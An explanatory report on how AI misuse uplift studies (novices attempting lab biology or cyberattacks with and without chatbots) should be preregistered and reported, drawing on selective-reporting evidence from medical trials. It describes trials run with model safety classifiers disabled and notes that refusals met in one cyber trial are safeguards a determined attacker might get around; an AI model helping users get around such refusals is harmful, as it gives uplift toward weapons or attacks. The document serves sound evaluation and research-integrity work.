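# Preregistration, reporting standards and transparency in studies of AI misuse uplift

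## What uplift studies are and how a report of one can mislead

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, compared with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the AI system, then compare the two groups' performance. The method suits ordinary work such as programming or customer service, but much of the interest in it concerns whether an untrained person could misuse a chatbot to make progress towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack that would otherwise be out of reach. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to score their models, cannot settle this because they test the model without a person using it.

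Such studies are still few. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run them and discussed 16 separate studies. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the AI system at random. The median study had 110 participants, and seven of the 16 dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Developers and governments nonetheless increasingly draw on this evidence when deciding how to release a model and what safeguards to add.

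Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because not every study finds that AI access improves performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, documents conflicting uses of the term. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute ties the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has applied it to the difference between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. A claim of "no uplift" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared.

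### The Active Site trial

The clearest example is a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

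For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks: measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless stand-ins: cells that had passed a screen for human pathogens, a safe laboratory strain of bacteria, and a virus that causes no disease and cannot copy itself unaided. The tasks were not biologically connected, so nobody carried out the whole procedure.

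The trial had two groups, or arms. Of the 153 participants, 76 used the internet alone and 77 used the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Firewalls blocked the internet arm from using AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Both arms could read discussion forums but could not post, and staff gave neither arm any technical instruction. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some dangerous exchanges, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could contribute. The AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the trial measured access to the leading models of one summer rather than to one fixed system.

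An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using a public source of random numbers. Participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard or how confidently they worked. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which participants had AI. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff judged them in batches that mixed the arms. The analysts learned which participants were in which arm (unblinding) only after the team had written its analysis plan and code.

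### The statistical terms

A primary outcome is the result that researchers name in advance as the study's main test, and secondary outcomes are the other results they name in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome before participants began. It was the proportion of participants in each arm who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The secondary outcomes were success on each core task individually and on the RNA task. The pipetting task was a warm-up. Active Site chose the joint measure because failure at any one core task would mean failure to make a virus. The measure is demanding, since a person with a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks would complete all three only one time in eight.

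A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI access had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, the threshold Hong and colleagues used.

A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to calculate it captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, but the size of the effect remains fairly uncertain.

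Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test because their hypothesis was directional. A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction, here that the AI arm did better, while a two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction. At the same significance threshold, a one-sided test makes a positive finding easier to reach, but it cannot show that AI made people perform worse.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The Active Site team planned for 90% power. It assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, and calculated that it needed about 75 people in each arm. If the true gap had been half as wide, the same number of people would have given the study much less power.

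*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a single go/no-go decision and would learn more from a rich description of how people work with AI. The point about description is good, especially for small pilots, but the point about decisions is weaker because developers have committed to risk thresholds and somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed one. Description also leaves researchers free to choose which observations to describe, so selective reporting remains a problem.

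### Ways to mislead with accurate numbers

A report can mislead even if every figure in it is correct, because researchers choose which figures to print and how to present them. The practices below are familiar from medical trials, and none of them requires dishonesty. After a year of work on a study, a team can easily persuade itself that the analysis with the most interesting result was the sensible one all along.

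Outcome switching means replacing, adding or dropping outcomes after registration without saying so. Suppose a team registers completion of three core tasks as its primary outcome, finds no difference, and then notices one in cell culture. It makes cell culture the paper's focus and omits the original outcome. Readers could not tell without looking up the registration.

A team can also keep its outcomes but choose among analyses after seeing the data. Under the Active Site design, for example, a team could analyse everyone the statistician randomised (the full analysis set) or only those who followed the study rules closely enough (the per-protocol set, here 128 people, which depended mainly on attending at least 35 sessions). It could count full success at a task or an intermediate milestone. Five tasks, two standards of success and two sets of people make 20 possible comparisons, not counting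 those of speed or number of attempts. Hong and colleagues made the full analysis set their primary one, which removes much of this freedom. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds choices specific to AI trials, such as how to specify the model and design the prompts.

Suppose that AI access has no effect and that a team tests for one at the 5% significance threshold. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that five independent tests all do so is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 23%, and with ten tests it rises to about 40%. If the team runs ten tests and reports only a significant one, readers will think the result had a 5% chance of occurring by coincidence, when the chance of getting at least one such result was about 40%.

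The 23% and 40% figures assume that the tests are independent, and tests on the same people rarely are. In the Active Site trial, participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt to produce a virus, so success at the two tasks was correlated. This overlap generally makes the chance of a false positive lower than those figures, but it stays above 5% unless the tests are near duplicates.

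A report can also mislead by presenting a post-hoc analysis, one that researchers chose after seeing the data, as if it had been planned. Post-hoc analyses are legitimate and often useful, and Hong and colleagues include one that pools all five tasks and label it as post-hoc. But a pattern that suggested a hypothesis cannot also serve as an independent test of it, and a reader who believes the researchers predicted the pattern will give it far more weight than it deserves.

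Stressing a favourable secondary result is subtler, because the paper may contain everything and mislead only through its title, abstract or press release. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 participants on three simulated attacks and gave half of them access to AI. The RAND team leads with the finding that estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, however, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. A writer who opened with that result and put the rest in an appendix would report nothing false but would leave most readers with the opposite impression.

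Finally, a team or its sponsor can leave a study unpublished. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the remaining three, for proprietary or security reasons. Those reasons may be sound, but someone who reads only the published studies cannot tell whether the missing ones would change their conclusions. These three studies also don't provide a fair estimate of how many are missing, because only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

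### Bias in either direction

In most sciences, researchers usually worry about false positives, because journals and careers reward discoveries. They guard against them with a strict threshold for statistical significance, and a stricter one when they run many tests. In uplift research, some people have reason to want a study to find uplift, and others have reason to want it to find none.

A developer may prefer not to find uplift, which can call for safeguards that cost money and annoy legitimate users. This preference does not determine the outcome, and companies have acted on unwelcome evidence. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Test results, including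 those of AI-assisted novices, have influenced recent decisions of this kind.

An author or a campaigner may gain from the opposite result, because an alarming number attracts press coverage and helps an application for funding or a case for regulation. These incentives are not evidence against any particular study. The Active Site trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

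Guards against false positives don't stop a team that wants a null result, and a stricter significance threshold makes a null result more likely. Running many tests also makes it more likely that at least one will give a null result. Suppose AI access has a real effect and a team runs five independent tests, each with the 90% power that Active Site planned for. The chance that at least one test misses the effect is about 41%, and a team that prefers a reassuring result can report that test as its main finding.

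A small study can easily miss real uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) compares the published studies with human participants. They include a 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic that had eight participants, reported no statistical test and found no evidence of uplift. Suppose four people worked with AI and four without, and each either passed or failed. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the result would reach one-sided significance at 5% in favour of AI only if all four with AI passed and all four without it failed. A finding of no evidence of uplift from so few people is therefore almost no evidence that uplift is absent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, provisionally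 recommends that reports make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have the statistical power to show.

The way a study is run can also push its result towards a null. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the comparison arm may use commercial AI tools after hours, which narrows the measured gap. In the Active Site exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Refusals by the model can narrow the gap too. Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial met refusals, so a small measured uplift there partly reflects safeguards that a determined attacker might get around. Even a large, well-run trial covers only the tasks in it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody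 studied.

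## What selective reporting did in medical trials

Selective reporting is hard to measure because readers of the published papers cannot count the missing ones. Antidepressants are an exception. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requires companies to register every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. Companies file their planned methods in advance and later submit the results obtained with those methods, along with the raw data. The FDA's reviews therefore cover trials that never reached a journal.

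### Published trials against the regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these reviews to check what journals had published about 12 antidepressants. They identified 74 trials with 12,564 patients and searched for an article on each. They then compared the result each article presented first with the FDA's verdict on the trial's primary outcome.

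The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

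The 11 converted trials are cases of outcome switching. In each, the result on the planned primary outcome was not statistically significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned result, and the other two gave it less prominence than the positive one.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much this inflated the apparent benefit, using a standard effect size: the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger, and the journal figure was higher for every one of the 12 drugs. Each drug still beat placebo once its trials were pooled, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect. That matters when a decision depends on how large the effect is.

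The comparison does not show whether companies and authors failed to submit articles or editors rejected them. Turner and colleagues also excluded articles that covered several trials, so some trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in some form.

### A disputed paper and its original records

Study 329 is the best-known case. Between 1994 and 1997, psychiatrists funded by the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline enrolled 275 adolescents with depression and gave them paroxetine (sold as Paxil), an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. Both primary outcomes came from the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression: the change in a patient's score, and whether the score fell by at least half or to 8 or below. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either outcome (the p-values were about 0.13 and 0.11). The 2001 paper nonetheless concluded that paroxetine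 was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents, relying on secondary outcomes for its claim of effectiveness.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's data. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily produce (p = 0.20). Neither drug differed from placebo on any primary or secondary efficacy outcome specified in advance. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and other serious adverse events, were more common in the paroxetine group.

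The finding on harms depended on access to original records. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the reanalysts had the original case report forms, on which clinicians record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. These forms, unlike a journal's summary tables, let them reclassify events they thought the first team had mislabelled, such as events recorded as "mood lability" that they judged to be the more serious "suicidality".

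Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) dispute much of this in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*. They object that the reanalysts knew which treatment each patient had received and that one of them had been an expert witness in lawsuits against the company. They add that the forms came from a non-random group of 85 patients who had withdrawn and eight whom the reanalysts had labelled suicidal. These objections have some force against the findings on harms, because classifying an event takes judgement, but much less against those on effectiveness, because both sides agree that the primary outcomes were not significant.

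The remaining disagreement about effectiveness is over when the secondary outcomes changed. Keller and colleagues say the academic authors added outcomes before unblinding, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited younger patients. That would be a legitimate change. Le Noury and colleagues say the sponsor changed the outcomes both before and after unblinding, and that they could find no document giving a scientific reason. A public, time-stamped record of the outcomes would have shown when each one entered the plan.

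Correction has been slow. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal cases. The charges included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal has not retracted the article. It attached its first warning, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed that suit in 2026 because the lawyer lacked legal standing. The lawyer has since sued again, this time to make Elsevier attach a corrective notice before it sells the article, according to Demasi, in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

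### Before and after registration became compulsory

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, in 2000. In 2004 the main association of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required registration for many trials. If selective reporting had been producing many of the positive results, fewer should have appeared after these changes.

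Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did.

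Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant positive result on another heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present that result as the main one, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) might have looked positive, almost exactly the earlier share. This is the paper's most suggestive figure, though it shows only that switching outcomes could account for the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to be the reason. Most trials of this size are published whatever their result, so a change in what journals accept is also unlikely to be the reason. But ordinary heart care improved over these decades, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more directly involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design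 cannot support a causal conclusion.

The dates weaken the case further, because none of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Trials also counted as registered if they were registered before their results were published, even if they had already begun. According to the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up those trials, but it could not have locked in the original plans before the trials began.

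An update to the antidepressant comparison is more informative because the FDA's files again provide the full set of trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment, compared with four of 37 (11%) such trials of the older drugs, by the update's count. The gap between the journals' effect size and the FDA's fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

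Of the 15 trials that were not positive, six were unpublished and two appeared only in a combined article, which highlighted a significant pooled result obtained with a different method of handling patients who dropped out. All eight concerned two of the drugs. The trials of the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, showed no sign of selective publication or switched outcomes.

Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the new rules played a major role. They also note that antidepressants had by then attracted lawsuits and a series of critical papers, and that companies might have improved substantially without any rules. Enforcement of the US law was weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines left uncollected. The improvement is real for this group of drugs, but its cause remains uncertain.

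### Registration without checking

Registration lets readers compare a trial's plan with the published paper, but someone has to make the comparison. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, comparing the published outcomes with those in each trial's protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials.

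They found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. The 87% includes any trial with an undeclared discrepancy, from an omitted minor outcome to a replaced main result, so it is not the share of papers that reached a misleading conclusion. The results do show that years of compulsory registration had not made accurate reporting of outcomes routine, even at the most prestigious journals.

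Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days. Publication rates ranged from 0% at some journals to 100% at others.

Some editors rejected the premise. One reply conceded that specifying outcomes in advance matters but added that "it is not an altar at which to worship", and argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong. That is true, and Study 329 may include an example. But CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has started if the paper declares the change, and the letters were about undeclared changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also disputed the facts, calling one criticism false, and Goldacre and colleagues answered that the journal was mistaken about how the paper had treated a planned primary outcome.

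Trial authors often responded in a similar way. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues found that authors frequently misunderstood the reporting rules. Some thought that outcomes chosen after a trial had begun still counted as specified in advance. Others dismissed registry entries as unreliable, argued that readers should trust the researchers, or attacked the critics personally. Most of these people were presumably not trying to deceive anyone. That makes the problem harder to fix, because a rule has little effect if neither authors nor editors think it has been broken.

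### A bare registration or a detailed plan

In economics and psychology, registered and unregistered studies appear in the same years, so comparing them avoids the main weakness of comparisons across decades.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant, which tends to leave an unnatural cluster of results just past the significance threshold. Preregistered trials as a whole showed no meaningful difference in p-hacking from the others. Trials that also had a complete pre-analysis plan, the economists' term for a statistical analysis plan written in advance, showed significantly less.

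The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects, but they had larger samples and more often included a calculation of statistical power.

Neither comparison assigned researchers at random to write a plan. Teams that write complete plans may be more careful in other ways, so the economics result probably overstates the effect of the plan itself. It still makes sense that detail should matter, because a registration that names an outcome but does not specify whom to include or which test to run leaves most of the choices open. In the Active Site trial, the choices of task, standard of success and set of participants alone allowed 20 comparisons, and naming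 "success at laboratory tasks" as the outcome would have ruled out none of them.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results just past the significance threshold. This method would miss selective reporting by a team that wanted a null result, as some sponsors of uplift studies might, because it would not produce that excess.

### Uplift studies without a regulator

Uplift studies offer much the same opportunities for selective reporting as drug trials, so the medical evidence is a good reason to expect selective reporting in uplift research if nothing prevents it. Nobody currently has the data to estimate how common it is in uplift studies.

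The main obstacle is that uplift research has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could count 23 unpublished trials because companies had to submit them to the regulator. No public body holds the plans and full data of every uplift study, so if a developer ran six studies and released two, outsiders would have no list showing the other four. The three unpublished studies that Paskov and colleagues counted became known only because researchers mentioned them in interviews.

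No law requires researchers to register an uplift study either. Active Site registered its trial voluntarily, and a team that expected an awkward result could choose not to. In medicine, much of the pressure to register came from journals, which refused unregistered trials. But many uplift results appear as preprints, company posts or sections of a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release), where no editor can require registration or receive a letter of correction.

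An uplift study would also be harder to reanalyze than Study 329 was. The Study 329 reanalysis depended on detailed records of individual patients, which researchers can share after removing identifying details. The equivalent records in an uplift study are conversations with the model and laboratory notes, some of which could help someone cause harm. A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold the material a critic would need, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is the developer's real reason.

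Drug sponsors want positive results, so readers of Kaplan and Irvin could take a fall in positive results as a possible sign of more honest reporting. A run of null results from AI developers' uplift studies would not support the same inference, because the developers may have hoped for null results.

Uplift research is a small enough field that a few people could compare every registered plan with its published report. The COMPare team checked 67 trials by hand, and only a few dozen uplift studies with human participants are likely to exist.

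## Writing and registering the plan before the data

Preregistration means writing down a study's hypotheses, outcomes and planned analyses before the data exist, or at least before the team has seen them, and depositing the record somewhere that gives it a date the team cannot change. Readers can check a report against this plan only if the plan is specific enough for the report to contradict it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends preregistration for all trials of this kind, but warns that it improves credibility only if researchers keep to the plan and openly report any deviations.

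### What the entry should contain

A registry entry begins with the hypothesis and its direction. Active Site's registration, for example, specified a one-sided test. When a difference falls in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is about half the two-sided one. A team that had not registered a direction could therefore turn a two-sided p-value of 8% into a significant 4% by claiming afterwards that it had only been interested in improvement.

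The plan should next define the study population. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields but had little practical experience. Without a definition set in advance, a team with such a sample could call its participants novices if AI helped them and science students if it did not. *Principles and Guidelines* advises defining participants by both their expertise in the subject and their familiarity with AI.

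The entry should then name the AI models and versions, the tools they can use and the safeguards that are on. Otherwise a developer could try several versions, or one model with and without its filters, and report only the most convenient result. Companies replace their models so quickly that the team running a long trial may not be able to name just one version. Hong and colleagues defined the AI arm by vendor, allowing any model from three companies, including new ones as they appeared. A rule like this still removes the team's discretion, but what the trial measures then depends on when the companies release their models.

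The size of any uplift also depends on the comparison arm, since AI will look more useful compared with a textbook than with a search engine. The entry should list each arm's resources, hours and training. Active Site told participants not to study the tasks outside the sessions, and it blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert. Fixing such rules in advance stops a team from later excluding people in the comparison arm on the grounds that they had too much help.

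A primary outcome needs a pass criterion as well as a name. Suppose participants receive a score out of 100 and AI mostly moves people from the 60s into the 70s. A pass mark of 70 would show uplift and a pass mark of 80 might show none, so a team that set the mark after seeing the scores could have either result. Active Site set a numerical standard for success at each task and a lower one for an intermediate milestone, and only the higher standard counted towards the primary outcome. (It later revised one of the pass marks, while still blinded.)

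A complete list of secondary outcomes limits what a team can later present as a prediction. The team can still report other results, but only as post-hoc findings. Besides its secondary outcomes, Active Site named one exploratory outcome, the time taken to succeed.

A fixed sample size stops a team from recruiting until it likes the result. If AI has no effect, a team that runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of participants, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. A team that wants a null result can instead stop before it has enough participants to detect anything but a large effect.

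The assumptions behind the sample size should also be in the entry so that others can check them. Active Site assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, with a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. Under those assumptions, 18.8% would succeed at all three tasks, as the team reported. The corresponding figures for the AI arm (58%, 85.5% and 63%) give 39.4%, compared with the reported 40.4%. Using the lower rate would raise the required sample from about 75 to about 82 people per arm. The discrepancy is minor and may come from the simulations behind the figures, but nobody could have found it if the team had published only the final number.

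Exclusion rules should specify which participants can be excluded from the analysis, on what grounds, and by whom. In the Active Site trial, an independent three-member committee that did not know which arm each participant was in used attendance logs and completion records to decide who belonged in the per-protocol set. The choice of set can determine whether a result is significant. For cell culture, the p-value was 0.059 among everyone randomised and 0.025 in the per-protocol set.

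People who drop out leave no result, so the plan needs a separate rule for missing data. In Active Site's study, two members of the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without using the tools. The main analysis counted them as not having completed the tasks. Without a rule, a team could exclude such people to raise an arm's success rate or include them to lower it.

The planned test should specify the exact method, because standard methods can disagree when successes are rare. Suppose nine of 76 people with AI succeed and three of 76 without it. A one-sided z-test, which relies on an approximation that works best with larger counts, gives a p-value of about 3.6%. Fisher's exact test gives about 6.5%. A team that could choose between them after seeing the data could call this result significant or not, as it pleased. (Active Site registered the z-test and switched to Fisher's test before unblinding.)

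The last item is the result that would count for or against concern. The statistical test doesn't cover this, though it can seem to, so teams can easily overlook it. A test for improvement can fail because AI makes no difference or because the study was too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which deals mainly with benchmarks, calls on developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. For an uplift study, this means naming the smallest improvement that would matter. The team can then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an improvement of that size.

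The table compares vague and precise entries for an invented study in which 400 people attempt a harmless computer-based exercise.

| Item | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | AI access affects performance. | The pass rate is higher in the AI arm than in the internet arm. |
| Population | Novices | Adults who have taken no university biology course and use a chatbot at least once a month |
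| AI system | A leading chatbot | Model X, version of 1 March, for the whole study; web search on; safety filters off |
| Comparison arm | No AI | Web search with AI summaries blocked; same hours and same training as the AI arm |
| Primary outcome | Success at the exercise | At least 80 points out of 100 on the final submission, from a scorer who does not know the arm |
| Secondary outcomes | Other measures of performance | Time to first passing submission; number of submissions |
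| Sample size | As many people as possible | 200 per arm; nobody compares the arms before the last person finishes |
| Exclusions | Unsuitable participants | None after random assignment |
| Missing data | Standard methods | A person who submits nothing counts as a fail. |
| Planned test | Appropriate tests | One-sided Fisher's exact test at 2.5% on everyone randomised |
| Meaning of the result | We will discuss the implications. | For concern: the 95% interval for the gap in pass rates is above zero and reaches 15 percentage points. Against: the whole interval is below 15 points. Otherwise: inconclusive. |

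The 15-point margin is a judgement, and another team might reasonably choose five points. Registering the margin means the team has to justify it before knowing which choice would support the conclusion it favours.

### Registries, protocols and registered reports

Registries differ mainly in how much they record and when the public can see it. AsPredicted, run by a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has a short form covering the hypothesis, outcomes, conditions, analyses, exclusions and sample size. A team can complete the form quickly, but it allows answers with little detail. Entries stay private until the team releases them, and there is no deadline for release.

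The Open Science Framework, run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, offers templates that range from a few open questions to long structured forms. It also accepts attachments, such as a full statistical analysis plan. A team can embargo an entry for up to four years, after which it becomes public automatically. If the team withdraws the entry, a public notice remains.

The American Economic Association's RCT Registry covers randomised trials in the social sciences. Entries become public at the start, though researchers can hide some details until later. The registry logs each edit with the time and the old and new wording. It also lists a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, for each uploaded document. Anyone with a copy can recompute the code, which will almost certainly differ if someone has altered the file.

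The economists' registry has the most useful default for a developer's uplift study, because outsiders learn at the start that the study exists. Registration with any of the three registries can't show whether a team had already seen its data when it registered.

A registry entry is usually shorter than the protocol, the full document describing how a trial will run. SPIRIT 2025 is the current guideline for writing medical trial protocols. Its 34-item checklist includes a section on open science, which covers registration, access to the protocol and analysis plan, and data sharing. An earlier extension, SPIRIT-AI, adds items for trials of AI systems. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, these include the system's intended use, how people interact with it, and how the team will handle model updates.

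SPIRIT would stop a team from forgetting to plan for events such as a new model arriving in week five. But a team with a poor plan can still complete the checklist. *Principles and Guidelines* also points out that both SPIRIT and its AI extension assume a medical setting with a fixed intervention and established regulators. Uplift studies have none of these. A team would have to add its own entries on blocking AI in the comparison arm and on safeguard settings.

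A registered report goes further by putting the plan through peer review. The researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data, so reviewers can still demand changes. If the journal approves the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the team follows the plan. This keeps the journal from favoring striking findings, and in uplift research it would also protect a null result from suspicion that someone had chosen it for publication. *Principles and Guidelines* counts this process as independent verification, which it ranks above a team's own statement that it registered.

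The main drawback of a registered report is delay. Two new models arrived during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and a review lasting several months could leave a team with approval to test a model that few people still used. A team could avoid this by specifying in its plan a rule for choosing the model, such as testing the highest scorer on a named benchmark on the day recruitment opens. A registered report also commits only the journal, so a sponsor with control over publication could still withdraw the study.

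### Entries that stay private

Teams have good reasons to keep an entry private for a time. Participants might read the hypothesis and change their behaviour, competitors might copy the design, and in this field the task descriptions may be hazardous. (A team could instead register confidentially with a government institute.)

A developer could register every study on AsPredicted but publish only the entries for studies whose results it liked. It could also register conflicting plans for one study and publish only the one that fitted the data. In both cases the published entry would be authentic, and readers would have no sign that others existed.

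If the registry controls the release, an embargo with an automatic end date prevents the team from keeping its plan hidden indefinitely. If the details must stay secret for longer, the team can publish the study's title, sponsor and expected completion date, along with a digital fingerprint of the hidden plan. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it lets readers confirm later that the plan is the original one. It cannot force the team to release the plan, but the public title lets outsiders notice a missing study and ask about it.

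### How Active Site registered its trial

Active Site used two AsPredicted entries. It registered the trial as #235922 before any participant activities began, so the team committed to its primary outcome and a one-sided test before it could see how anybody performed. Active Site could also have filed other, private entries, though nothing in the published record suggests that it chose among several plans.

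The team registered the statistical analysis plan separately, as #249463, after the trial had started but before unblinding. If the blinding held, the analysts could not have picked methods because they favoured one arm. They could still have known how many participants had succeeded overall, though not which arm was ahead, and the low numbers did prompt the change of test. Knowing the total can lead a team to choose outcomes with enough successes to analyse. That is usually sensible, but it makes a late plan weaker evidence than an early one.

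AsPredicted's time stamp also dates only the plan, so readers depend on the team's account for the date of unblinding. The arms worked in separate spaces, so an observer could have inferred a participant's arm from where they worked. Active Site therefore gave each participant a pseudonym for daily work and a secret code for submitting samples, which kept assessors from linking a sample to a person. A database log of when each team member first opened the assignment list would be stronger evidence than a description of these procedures.

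Hong and colleagues link to an appendix to the registration and to the full analysis plan on the organisation's own website. A team can change a file on its own site without anyone noticing, so such a copy is good evidence of the original plan only if something ties it to the dated registry entry, such as a digital fingerprint of the file recorded in that entry.

The random assignment is the most checkable part of the record. A team that generates random assignments privately can discard the first set and draw again. With 20 draws to choose from, it could typically find one that favoured the AI arm, for example on prior experience, by a margin that a single draw would reach only about one time in 20. Readers would see a properly random procedure and would not know about the other 19 draws.

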